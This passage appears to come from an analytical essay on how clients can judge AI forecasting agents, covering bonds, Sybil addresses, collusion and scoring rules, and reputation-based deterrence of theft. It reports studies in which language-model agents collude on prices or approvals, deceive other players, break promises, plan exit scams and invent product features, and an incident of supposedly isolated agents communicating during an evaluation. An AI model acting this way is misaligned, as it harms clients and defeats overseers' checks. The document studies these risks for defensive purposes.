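A client could use a quick test from *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026), which excludes buyers who trade mostly with a few partners. The test adds up the squares of each partner's share of the buyer's trading, and buyers who score 0.5 or higher are excluded. A buyer with one partner scores 1, a buyer with two equal partners scores 0.5, and a buyer with three scores 0.33. A self-dealer could pass by dealing equally with three colluding addresses, while an honest new agent with only one bond-taker so far would fail.

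Tracing payments gives stronger evidence. Sirolly and colleagues traced the money behind the 1,028 addresses to a single address, which had sent about $5,000 to each of six others within a few hours. A client could look for similar links between an agent and its bond-takers, but someone who controls both can hide the links by sending the money through a large exchange such as Binance.

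## When forecasters or bond-takers coordinate

Tracing payments can expose one controller behind several addresses, but agents with different controllers can act together too. Rival forecasters can agree on what to report, and bond-takers can agree on whose bonds not to take. A payment rule that makes honesty the best choice for each agent acting alone may stop working once agents can make deals.

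### Two forecasters who split the difference

Suppose a sponsor pays two agents for their forecasts of a rate cut, using the Brier score. Each agent receives $1,000 times 1 − (*x* − *p*)², where *p* is the probability it states and *x* is 1 if the cut happens and 0 if it doesn't. One agent believes the probability is 40%, and the other believes it is 60%.

| | The cut comes | It doesn't |
|---|---:|---:|
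| Agent that says 40% | $640 | $840 |
| Agent that says 60% | $840 | $640 |
| **Total if both are honest** | **$1,480** | **$1,480** |
| **Total if both say 50%** | **$1,500** | **$1,500** |

By both saying 50%, they gain $20 whatever happens. The reason is that squared errors split into two parts. If *q* is the average of *n* forecasts, then

$$\sum_i (p_i-x)^2 = \sum_i (p_i-q)^2 + n(q-x)^2.$$

When every agent reports *q*, the first term on the right is zero, and the group keeps the difference. The gain grows with the square of the disagreement, so agents that believe 20% and 80% would gain $180.

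Chun and Shachter (2012) call this arbitrage in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*. They proved that every strictly proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event allows it whenever group members disagree, although under other rules the best joint report may not be the plain average.

The deal depends on a side payment because each agent expects, by its own estimate, $760 from an honest forecast and only $750 from saying 50%. They can agree that the agent whose belief was on the wrong side of 50% will pay the other $100. If the cut comes, the agent that believed 60% ends up with $850 and the other with $650, so each has $10 more than it would have received for an honest forecast.

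The forecasters don't need to know about the scheme. Chun and Shachter describe a web portal that collects people's forecasts, submits the average, and pays each person what their own forecast would have earned. The portal makes a guaranteed profit without knowing anything about the event. A platform that hosts many forecasting agents could do the same.

For a client, the lost $20 matters less than the lost information. Suppose the market price is 50% for a series of events that really happen 90% of the time. An expert says 90%, and an ignorant agent says 50%. If they collude, both say 70%:

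| | Honest expert | Honest ignorant agent | Either one when colluding |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average Brier score | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Average edge over the price | 0.16 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Average payment | $910 | $750 | $870 |

The ignorant agent now has the track record of an expert. It earns $120 more per forecast, so it can repay the $40 that the expert loses. To the client, the two agents agree and appear equally skilled, but only one of them knows anything.

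Chun and Shachter note an exception. If the client wants only the weighted average of the forecasts, and the group reports exactly that average, the client loses nothing. But the group can also profit from reporting other numbers. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, give the example of three experts who believe 40%, 50% and 90%. Any joint report from 54.6% to 63.7% guarantees them a profit, so the client can't infer their true average of 60%. Forecasters can also collude without giving identical reports, which would look suspicious. In the first example, the pair could say 49% and 51% and still gain $19.80 of the $20.

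### Why two proofs seem to disagree

The weighted-score pool, which compares each forecaster's score with the average in the pot, allows the same trick. Chun and Shachter showed that a group's gain there is its usual gain multiplied by the outsiders' share of the wagers. In the earlier pool, one forecaster wagered $100 on 80% and two others wagered $50 each, on 60% and 30%. If the forecasters at 80% and 30% both report their weighted average, about 63%, together they receive $2.08 more than by reporting their own forecasts, whatever the outcome, and the third forecaster pays for it. A group that includes everyone gains nothing, because the pool only redistributes the wagers.

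Yet Lambert and colleagues wrote that their pool is "group strategyproof", meaning that a group earns the most on average only when all its members report honestly. Both results are correct, but they assume different things about the members' beliefs. Lambert and colleagues calculate the group's average payout from a single probability. If both agents believe 50%, no joint report has a higher average payout than 50%. Chun and Shachter's agents have different beliefs, so the group has no single probability to report. The agent that believes 40% thinks the pair would do best if both said 40%, and the other thinks both should say 60%. Saying 50% is a compromise that pays both of them for certain.

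The deal also works only if the agents still disagree after discussing it. In *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms*, Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2014) explicitly assume that beliefs are "immutable to the actions of others". Agents that learn from each other may arrive at one shared probability, and then the group does best by reporting it honestly.

Agents that share evidence can mislead a client even when they report honestly. Suppose two agents start at 50% and each finds separate evidence that raises its estimate to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If they share their evidence, the odds become 16 to 1, and both report 94%. A client that combines these reports as if they were independent will get odds of 256 to 1, or 99.6%.

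### Payment rules that resist collusion

In the ordinary pool, a copycat profits by reporting the average of everyone else's forecasts. *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* (Chen, Devanur and colleagues, 2014) proposes a pool that compares each forecaster's score with the score of the others' average forecast, so the copycat earns nothing. The organiser keeps the difference, which would be $3.54 in the earlier $200 pool. Splitting a wager across addresses still brings no benefit.

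The change removes guaranteed profits for individuals but not for groups. If three forecasters wager $100 each and two of them believe 40% and 60%, those two gain $1 for certain by both saying 50%, compared with only 67 cents in the ordinary pool.

*Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) proposes a rule under which a group's total payment depends only on the sum of its forecasts. A higher sum earns more if the event happens and less if it doesn't, so no coordinated change can raise the total in both cases. But the rule works only if all forecasts stay at least a fixed distance from 0% and 100%, and the payments can be impractically large. For five agents limited to forecasts between 10% and 90%, Freeman and colleagues estimate that the sponsor might have to pay around $10 trillion. Dividing all payments by a large number would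 make the rule affordable, but agents whose average forecast is near 50% would then have almost nothing at stake.

They also considered simpler rules that pay each agent only on its own forecast. Such a rule is safe from arbitrage only if it gives agents at most two choices, such as a prize for being on the right side of 50%. The original bet of $1,000 against $250 meets this condition because an agent can only take it or decline. Having only two choices protects the bet against this kind of collusion, but it is also why the client learns so little from it. Another safe rule pays every agent the score of the median forecast, so good and bad forecasters earn the same.

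Chun and Shachter had thought it unlikely that any strictly proper rule could rule out arbitrage completely. Neyman and Roughgarden found one. With *m* forecasters, it pays forecaster *i*

$$S(p_i) - (m-1)^2\,S(\bar p_{-i}) + \alpha\,\bar p_{-i}(x).$$

Here *S* is a version of the Brier score that runs from −1 to 1, where higher is better, and *p̄<sub>−i</sub>* is the average of the others' forecasts. The last term is a constant *α* times the probability that this average gave to the actual outcome. For a yes-or-no event, *α* must be negative or at least 4(*m* − 1)². The first two terms make a group's total depend only on its average forecast, and the last ensures that changing this average loses the group money under at least one outcome. The sponsor doesn't need to know who is colluding or how they share the proceeds.

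The rule still lets groups gain on average, as Neyman and Roughgarden acknowledge. Suppose ten agents all believe 50%. The factor (*m* − 1)² is then 81, so each agent's payment depends mostly on how badly the others do. If they all report 100% instead, each expects to earn 40 points more, although its own score can vary by only two points.

Sybil addresses are an even bigger problem. Suppose there are three forecasting addresses, *α* is 16 and everyone believes the probability is 60%. A controller with two of the addresses expects 13.5 points from reporting 60% on both and 14.8 from reporting 100% on both. Under the formula, any controller with two or more addresses does best by reporting 0% or 100% from all of them.

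Edwards (2024), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, tries to stop colluders from gaining on average by pairing forecasters at random. Each forecaster receives its own score minus its partner's, so two colluders paired with each other can't increase their total. But Edwards's proof considers only that case. If the draw pairs them with outsiders instead, the agents that believe 40% and 60% gain the usual $20 by both saying 50%. With 100 forecasters, this happens 98 times in 99, and they lose nothing the other time. A second version, which compares each forecaster with its neighbour in a random ring, has a similar weakness.

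*Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) proposes a newer design specifically for language models. It pays each model its wager times its advantage over the others, minus a charge that grows with the square of the wager. A model then does best by wagering in proportion to its expected advantage, which makes stakes more informative, and by reporting its current belief, even if it has learned from the others. But two models can still gain by averaging their reports. In a large pool, a controller can also gain by splitting its wager across Sybil addresses, since an even split across ten cuts the total charge to a tenth.

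| Payment rule | Prevents certain gains by groups | Prevents average gains by groups | Makes extra addresses useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted-score pool | No | No | Yes, if their forecasts match |
| Chen and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| Freeman and colleagues, with limited forecasts | Yes | No | No |
| Neyman and Roughgarden | Yes | No | No |
| Edwards | No | No | No |
| Luo and colleagues | No | No | No |

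None of these rules handles side payments, unknown coalitions and Sybil addresses together. Even with a perfect rule, the client could still face an ignorant agent that bought an expert's forecast and reported it as its own.

### Bond-takers who look the other way

Suppose the events an agent predicts happen only 60% of the time, so anyone who takes the other side of its usual bet gains $250 on average. A few professional bond-takers might still choose not to bet against the agent, because it doesn't bet against their agents.

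An observer would see a series of bonds that nobody bet against, and an excellent forecaster's bonds might look the same. Open entry helps, since any outsider can collect the $250 that the cartel passes up. But if it costs $100 to work out whether a forecast is weak, checking is profitable for an outsider only when more than 40% of the unchallenged forecasts are weak. A careful cartel could stay below that level. The client should therefore ignore the absence of challengers and score every forecast against the outcome.

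An agent without such friends can pay bond-takers to stay out. Each one who recognises that the forecast is weak will want at least $250. If the agent stands to gain $100 from a client, it can offer up to $350 in total, which is enough for one bond-taker but not two. If it plans to steal $10,000, it can pay off 41. The public record again shows only that nobody took the bond.

Open entry is a stronger defence here. Cheap addresses usually help a cheating agent, but in this case they let anyone open an address, threaten to take the bet and demand a bribe, so every bribe the agent pays attracts more claimants. The agent also can't bribe bond-takers it doesn't know about.

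A cartel can also attack an honest rival by disputing its results. On UMA, where the bond is usually $750, the cartel could pay $7,500 to dispute ten correct results and keep them pending for several days. That might be worthwhile if the client with $10,000 is about to choose between the rival and a thief. Betting against the rival does less harm. If the rival's events happen 90% of the time, each $250 bet against it gives the rival $125 on average.

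An observer who saw an agent's results constantly disputed might blame the agent, so a track record should show who started each dispute and who won. Open entry lets attackers return under new addresses, but it also lets strangers help defend the victim. On Augur, strangers would have a reason to help, because the winning side of a dispute earns 50% on its stake.

Bond-takers can also agree on terms. If they all offer $120 against the agent's $1,000 instead of $250, an agent that is right 90% of the time earns $8 per forecast on average, down from $125. An observer would see similar, low offers and few agents willing to accept them. A newcomer could attract those agents by offering $150, and would still expect to gain $80 on a forecast it thought had an 80% chance of coming true.

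### Collusion among language models

Most experiments on collusion between AI agents involve prices, so they are most relevant to bond-takers that agree on terms. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes a common design, taken from earlier work by Fish and others, in which two language models repeatedly set prices for competing products. Each model sees the past prices and results and writes down plans for its next turn, but the two cannot message each other. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, GPT-4 agents in the original experiment quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions raised or lowered prices.

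More competitors make collusion harder. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), three agents that valued future profits charged 36% more than the competitive benchmark, four charged 11% more and five charged 3% more. Collusion also broke down when language models competed with simpler learning programs, which couldn't interpret their pricing signals. This suggests that open entry would weaken a cartel of bond-takers fairly quickly, unless the cartel also controls the newcomers' addresses.

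Communication makes collusion easier. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes an auction experiment in which sellers colluded much more when they could message each other. Regulatory oversight reduced the collusion, while pressure from an authority figure increased it. Reading the models' reasoning does not reliably reveal collusion. In another study, the most collusive model openly stated that it intended to cooperate, but the model whose stated reasoning was most faithful also kept prices above the competitive level. Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated markets.

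Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, studied something closer to a cartel whose members don't challenge each other. Two agents each checked a piece of code and then accepted or rejected the other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept only after seeing the other's complete log. The logs ran to at least 2,000 characters, but each message could hold only 200, so following the rules meant always rejecting. The agents earned points for verdicts that matched the real quality of the work, so accepting usually scored better. Cahyono counted it as collusion when both agents accepted despite the rules.

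The experiment saved 15 histories for each of three models in which a pair had started colluding, then restarted each history with one thing changed:

| | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both accept while rewards continue | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Both accept after learning that rewards have stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Rewards stop and a newcomer replaces one agent: the remaining agent accepts | 73% | 99% | 56% |
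| Same situation: the newcomer accepts | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rewards continue with a newcomer: collusion returns within five rounds | 15 of 30 runs | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Rewards stop and both agents lose their memory: both accept | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that never received rewards never colluded. While rewards continued, collusion returned in 69 of 90 runs with a newcomer based on a different model. An unexplained ten-point penalty for each improper acceptance barely changed the behaviour of two models and had no clear effect on the third. When Cahyono let the agents send complete logs, colluding pairs went back to checking properly and accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work.

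"Collusion" is a harsh word for some of this, because the agents faced a rule they couldn't satisfy and accepting was usually the right answer. A bond market also gives newcomers the opposite incentive, since they earn money by challenging weak forecasts. Still, the experiment suggests that replacing one member of a cartel may achieve little while members still benefit from ignoring problems, and that bond-takers may keep trusting a familiar agent out of habit after the original reason for trusting it has gone.

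### Similar errors without an agreement

Agents can behave like a cartel without coordinating. Suppose a popular model puts the chance of a rate cut at 80% when it is really 60%. Every bond-taker that runs the model will think $250 against $1,000 is only a fair bet, so they all decline and pass up an average gain of $250. The observer sees that nobody took the bet, just as if the bond-takers had been bribed. Adding more bond-takers that run the same model wouldn't help, but adding one with a different model or better data might.

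Statisticians have a simple way to measure how much a group of similar forecasters adds. If *n* equally accurate forecasters make errors with a correlation of *ρ* between each pair, their average is only as reliable as that of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten agents are worth 1.8 independent agents, and no number of them is worth more than two.

It is less clear how strongly the errors of AI forecasters are correlated. Cahyono cites a finding that models from the same family more often converge on the same choice when they can't communicate. The models in the World Cup experiment came from different companies and still agreed on most matches, but good forecasters should often agree on the favourite, so this doesn't show that they shared mistakes. The Kalshi test is more worrying because every model in it was overconfident.

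Copies of one model can still add something if they have different information. In one of Luo and colleagues' experiments, 4, 8 or 12 copies of a medical model answered the same questions, and only one randomly chosen copy received a relevant research abstract. The copies learned to wager more when they had an advantage. What an agent has read may therefore matter to a client as much as which model it runs.

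A client could test whether agents are colluding or merely similar by putting the same question to fresh copies of their models, with the same information and no contact with one another. If the copies make the same mistake as the agents, the agents could have made it without colluding. If the copies disagree with one another while the agents in the market keep matching, collusion is more likely. The client has to run this test itself, because a controller's promise of isolation may not hold. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported that supposedly isolated agents had been communicating during an evaluation. The client also needs to know which models and data the agents use, and controllers in an open market don't have to disclose either.

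## Whether accurate forecasters behave well

Imagine that the client has ruled out every trick described so far. The track record is long, it contains all of one controller's forecasts, and the bond-takers were strangers. The client can then be fairly sure that the agent is good at forecasting interest rates. But before it hands over $10,000, it needs to trust the agent in at least four ways:

| Kind of trustworthiness | What the client wants to know | How much it learns from bonded forecasts |
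|---|---|---|
| Competence | Can the agent do the job? | Much about forecasting, less about other work |
| Calibration | Do events it calls 80% likely happen 80% of the time? | Much, on similar questions |
| Honesty in reports | Does it say what it believes, even when nobody will check? | Little beyond the scored questions |
| Loyalty | Does it serve the client when betrayal would pay? | Almost nothing |

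Language models often have some of these qualities without the others. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes probes, small programs that estimate a model's confidence from its internal activity. On two models, the probes were much better calibrated than the models' stated probabilities. A stated probability can therefore be worse than the information behind it, even if nobody intends to deceive.

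More competent models aren't necessarily more honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) put 27 models under pressure to lie. Models trained with more computing power got more facts right but tended to be less honest (a correlation of about −0.6).

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a game where four agents choose among four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth 2 points to an agent alone and 1 point each to two agents who share. An agent that enters the fourth room loses a point. Only one agent knows which room that is, and it can warn the others or keep quiet. Eight models played this role in 392 runs and behaved deceptively in 73% of them, although nobody had told them to. The rate ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, and it didn't fall as models within a family became more capable.

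That definition of deception is broad because it includes staying silent, but Opus 5 steered another agent towards the bad room in 90% of its runs. Bluffing may count as fair play in a game, so the rates don't apply directly to a market.

Models don't reliably keep promises either. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned nine models a public promise about their next move, then let them move in private. The models broke the promise in 56.6% of scenarios. This is weak evidence of disloyalty because the researchers wrote the promises, breaking them carried no penalty, and some broken promises harmed nobody.

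Testing the model also leaves out the controller. A model that would never steal on its own might still follow its controller's instructions to send money to a certain address, and the controller can replace a model that refuses.

### Three agents with excellent records

The simplest problem is a thief that forecasts accurately. Its controller rents a good model, builds a genuine forecasting record and then takes the client's money. The client's best earlier test passed half of the skilled agents and one in 160 of the ignorant ones. Suppose 100 agents apply, of whom 20 are reliable, 72 are ignorant and 8 are thieves with good models. About ten reliable agents, four thieves and perhaps one ignorant agent will pass. The client needs odds of better than 20 to 1 that an agent that passes is reliable, but it gets about 2 to 1. A longer test would screen out the ignorant agent but not the thieves,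 who forecast as well as the honest agents.

Another agent might tell the truth only when someone scores its statements. It gives a client its real probability of a rate cut, then calls a risky fund safe because the fund pays it a $50 commission. No scoring rule applies to the second statement. In a variation of the four-room game, Casey and colleagues told all the players that one of them knew which room was bad. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. The models may have become more honest because others could now catch them, but the announcement may also have suggested that they were expected to give a warning.

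The client can make it harder for the agent to tell which claims will be scored by collecting them all first and then choosing some at random. If a misleading claim earns the agent $50 and costs it a $1,000 bond when the client checks, the client has to check more than one claim in 20 to make misleading claims unprofitable on average. This works only for claims that somebody can eventually prove true or false.

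The third agent behaves well until a large enough client arrives. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated an online shop where GPT-4o, a model from 2024, played both buyers and sellers. When only customer ratings kept sellers in check, their answers to questions before they acted showed that all of them planned to cheat near the end, when ratings would no longer matter. About 63% showed an intention to return under a new identity. Plans are weaker evidence than actions, and the simulation had only five runs, but nobody had suggested these plans to the sellers.

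### Why accuracy might still be a good sign

Some of the skills that make a good forecaster also protect a client. An agent that looks for evidence against its view, and knows when it is unsure, is less likely to lose someone's savings through carelessness. Careful reasoning may also make an agent more honest. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that models became more honest the longer they reasoned, and that small disturbances easily turned deceptive answers into honest ones. If the same reasoning improves forecasts, accuracy is at least weak evidence of honesty.

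Honesty learned on one task might also carry over to others. Casey and colleagues trained an open model to prefer honest answers even when someone disturbs its inputs, then put it in the four-room game, where it behaved deceptively in only 6% of runs. Proper scoring rules also reward honest answers, but on a much narrower range of questions, and a controller can always give the model different instructions for the rest of its work.

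The most convincing reason to expect accurate forecasters to behave well is that a good record is worth protecting. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models write product listings in a simulated market. When the models faced competition, they invented product features in 63% to 80% of listings, even though they had been told to be honest. The researchers then lowered a seller's reputation, and so its sales, when customers complained too often. After each drop, the seller received a note asking it to reconsider whatever behaviour might have caused it. Sellers invented far fewer features under these rules, but kept inventing them when lying carried no penalty.

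Stating the reputation rule in the prompt without the note didn't produce the same self-correction. An agent with a record to protect may not connect its losses with its conduct. A good reputation can also help an agent get away with misconduct. The simulation assumed, without measuring it, that a misled customer was about 4.6 times as likely to complain about a seller with no reputation as about a fully trusted one. It seems realistic that customers check a trusted seller less. Yang and colleagues compensated by making the penalty harsher for sellers with better reputations.

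### When a good reputation is worth betraying

Gatta and colleagues model an agent that repeatedly chooses between honest work and theft. In their model, reputation is a form of capital that brings in future income. It has two parts, the agent's average score and the depth of its record, each measured from 0 to 1. Together they determine how much money clients entrust to the agent in each period. In the paper's simulations, this amount is proportional to the square root of the product of score and depth, so an agent with a perfect score but a depth of 0.25 attracts half as much money as one with the same score and a depth of 1.

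An honest agent collects a fee each period and decides how much effort to make. Effort costs money now but improves the agent's score later. An agent that steals can keep its old address with a damaged record or open a new one with almost no record.

Let *v* be the money entrusted to the agent, *θ* the share it could steal, *f* its fee as a share of *v*, and *C* the cost of restarting. The agent also puts up a stake of *S* dollars, which it forfeits if it steals, and locking up each dollar costs it *a*. Leaving out effort, theft earns *θv* − *S* − *C* in the current period and honest work earns *fv* − *aS*. The two are equal when

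$$S = \frac{\theta v-fv-C}{1-a}.$$

Suppose the client's safeguards leave half of the $10,000 open to theft. The agent charges 5%, restarting costs it $500, and locked money costs 2%. The stake that removes the immediate temptation is then

$$\frac{5{,}000-500-500}{0.98},$$

or about $4,080. If honest work also took $200 of effort, the figure would rise to about $4,290.

A $1,000 forecast bond is much too small to deter theft. An agent that stole would make $3,500 even if it lost the bond, compared with $480 for honest work. Usually it would keep the bond and make $4,500, because taking the client's money doesn't make an interest-rate forecast fail.

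These figures ignore the fees that an honest agent would earn later. How much those fees matter depends on the discount factor, the value to the agent today of a dollar earned next period. The table uses the paper's simplest case, where reputations change so slowly that an honest agent keeps attracting $10,000 and a restarted one keeps attracting much less, here $500. The middle columns show the value of each choice without a stake.

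| Discount factor | Staying honest | Stealing once and restarting | Smallest stake that prevents theft |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | $500 | $4,500 | $4,080 |
| 0.80 | $2,500 | $4,600 | $2,320 |
| 0.85 | $3,333 | $4,642 | $1,500 |
| 0.90 | $5,000 | $4,725 | None |
| 0.95 | $10,000 | $4,975 | None |

A patient agent may therefore stay honest without a stake, but only if clients are cautious with newcomers. If a restarted agent could attract $2,000 instead of $500, an agent with a discount factor of 0.90 would do best by stealing in every period, because that would be worth $9,000 to it, compared with $5,000 for honesty.

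The model also shows when a better reputation makes theft more tempting. With no stake and slowly changing reputations, it does so if

$$\theta > \frac{f}{1-\beta},$$

where *β* is the discount factor. The right-hand side is the value of all present and future fees per dollar entrusted. In the example, the two sides are equal at *β* = 0.90. An agent with a factor of 0.80 stays honest while clients entrust it with less than $1,600, and steals once they entrust it with more. A spotless record with small clients is just what such an agent would have before it robbed a large one.

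Stakes can make honesty less attractive relative to theft for very patient agents. At a discount factor of 0.99, each extra dollar of stake costs an honest agent about $2 over time but reduces the gain from theft by only about $1. Gatta and colleagues prove that, in the simplest case, this never leads an honest agent to steal as long as locking up a dollar costs less than the fee on a dollar entrusted. They leave open what happens when stakes are so expensive that honest work is no longer profitable.

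They also solved the model numerically for cases beyond the simplest one, using a grid of 300 scores by 300 depths, with 70% of the money open to theft and a 6% fee. Larger stakes and greater patience generally narrowed the range of reputations at which theft was profitable. When reputations changed slowly and the discount factor was 0.90, raising the stake from zero to 30% of the money entrusted eventually removed the incentive to steal at every reputation. The simple formulas became less accurate when each new rating had more influence on the agent's score.

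Theft was also profitable at fewer reputation levels when the thief had to restart with almost no reputation than when it kept part of it. This is a problem for clients who rely on forecasting records, because a thief may keep its whole record and show it to the next client. The record would deter theft only if someone attached proof of the theft to it and future clients checked for that proof.

Gatta and colleagues also found that, when agents were assumed never to steal, a larger stake led them to make less effort because it reduced their profit from future business. They therefore favour the smallest stake that prevents theft. Agents also made less effort when their score was already high, and more when their record was longer. These results come from theory and simulation in which ratings follow predictably from effort, so they can't establish how patient real controllers are or how much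 those controllers could steal.

### When the agent forecasts its own work

When an agent puts up a stake on meeting a specification by Friday, the stake works as a performance bond. It gives the agent a reason to do the job well, but it provides little evidence about the agent's foresight.

Suppose careful work costs the agent $300 and succeeds 95% of the time, while careless work costs $50 and succeeds 40% of the time. If the agent forfeits a bond of *B* when it fails, the average costs are 300 + 0.05*B* for careful work and 50 + 0.60*B* for careless work. Careful work is cheaper once the bond exceeds about $455. This holds whether or not the agent is loyal, as long as somebody can check the result.

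Lei and colleagues tested a similar bond in their simulated shop. A seller earned $4 by honestly selling a high-quality product and $6 by selling a low-quality one as high-quality. Sellers could back a claim of high quality with $8, which went to the buyer if a $1 check proved the claim false. A seller caught lying about a backed product lost $2 overall, and such lies earned less on average than honesty if buyers checked more than a quarter of them.

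Average counterfeit sales fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run after the researchers introduced these stakes, even though total sales rose. But when the researchers told sellers about a price war, counterfeit sales averaged 8.0 with stakes and 9.8 without, a difference well within the variation between runs. Buyers in the experiment learned a product's true quality after purchase, whereas an investment manager's client may wait years to learn how good the manager is.

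Agents are poor judges of whether they will succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks and asked fresh copies of each model to review its finished work. The copies of Gemini 3 Pro predicted a 77% success rate, but the actual rate was 22%. An agent that believed this prediction would expect to lose an average of $230 on a $1,000 bond, but would actually lose $780. Asking the copies to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence but didn't remove it. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) later found that agents still overestimated their own scores on average.

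Some models become more careful after losses. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine programming contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. The models could do about half of the tasks. Their decisions made sense given their estimated chances of success, but those estimates were too high. After some failures, Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 turned down more contracts and earned more, while several others hardly changed. A client could therefore learn something from which jobs an agent declines.

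Agents may be even worse at predicting misconduct. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) asked 17 leading models to predict misalignment from training data. They scored between 0.48 and 0.65, where 0.5 is no better than chance. When models made such forecasts about themselves, the score was 0.448. The task may just be hard, but a client shouldn't put much weight on an agent's forecast that it will behave well, even if the forecast is sincere.

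A performance bond covers only what the client can check. An agent can deliver a program on time that passes every test and still copy the client's customer list. It may also neglect whatever the tests leave out, since work on those parts won't help it keep its bond.

Choosing a test is hard for the client with $10,000. If the agent posted a bond that the account would hold at least $10,000 at the end of the year, an honest manager could lose the bond in a bad market, and a thief could keep it by waiting until January to steal the money. The agent could instead post a bond on a promise to send money only to addresses on an agreed list. A program can check that promise, but it can usually also block a forbidden payment, which is better than punishing the agent afterwards.

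### Limiting what an agent can do

A program on the blockchain could let the agent trade with the client's money but not withdraw it. The agent could still steal some of it, for example by buying worthless tokens from a confederate at a high price. So the client also has to decide how much authority to give the agent and which parts of its record should count.

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes keeping a separate reputation card for each type of work. In its example, two agents apply to do a security audit of a program that controls $10 million. The first has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, confirmed by automated tests. The second has completed 50 debugging tasks at 88% and 30 security audits at 85%, with the audits confirmed by expert reviewers. A single overall score would probably favour the first agent. With separate cards, the client ignores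 the debugging records and chooses the second.

The cards also record how strict each check was, so ten security tasks approved by an automated scanner count for less than ten approved by experts. An agent with weak evidence may have to put up more collateral, start with less important jobs or accept more limited access to data and tools. The example is invented, and Chishti and colleagues haven't measured how well skill carries over between tasks. But a client can still prefer direct evidence of security skill, even if debugging skill is some use in security. By the same reasoning, a card for interest-rate forecasts shouldn't count as a card for looking after money.

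*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes reputation, which is an agent's public history, from trust, which is a private threshold that depends on the job. An agent with an excellent reputation may still fall short of what a client requires for a risky task. It may also have earned that reputation by accepting only easy work, much as a forecaster can improve its score by choosing easy questions.

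Under their proposal, agents gain authority as they earn trust. A new agent might have a limit on each transaction and need a person's approval, while an established one works with less supervision. For high-stakes work, an agent gets access only to what it needs, only while it needs it, and loses that access if its reputation suddenly drops. If it delegates part of the job to another agent, it can pass on only the permissions needed for that part. Clients should also divide a job into pieces small enough to check, and stop the work or call in a person if something goes irreversibly wrong.

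These are proposals rather than tested systems, but the earlier figures give an idea of what a spending limit could do. With no stake, half of the money open to theft, a 5% fee and a $500 restart cost, the immediate temptation disappears when the client entrusts less than

$$\frac{500}{0.50-0.05},$$

or about $1,110. A limit that rises with the agent's reputation needs more care, because an impatient agent may be waiting for it to rise.

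A client's own limit also doesn't protect it from an agent with many clients. If 20 clients each entrusted $1,100, the agent could steal $11,000 and pay the restart cost only once. After subtracting that cost and $1,100 in lost fees, it would gain $9,400. The limit has to cover the total the agent holds for all its clients, roughly as AgentValve's links of trust do for payments.

The client may not need to give the agent any money to manage. It could buy the agent's forecasts and place the trades itself or through a simple program. The agent could still skew a forecast to profit from the client's next trade, but the outcome of that forecast is public, so a bond is far better suited to discouraging this than to preventing theft.
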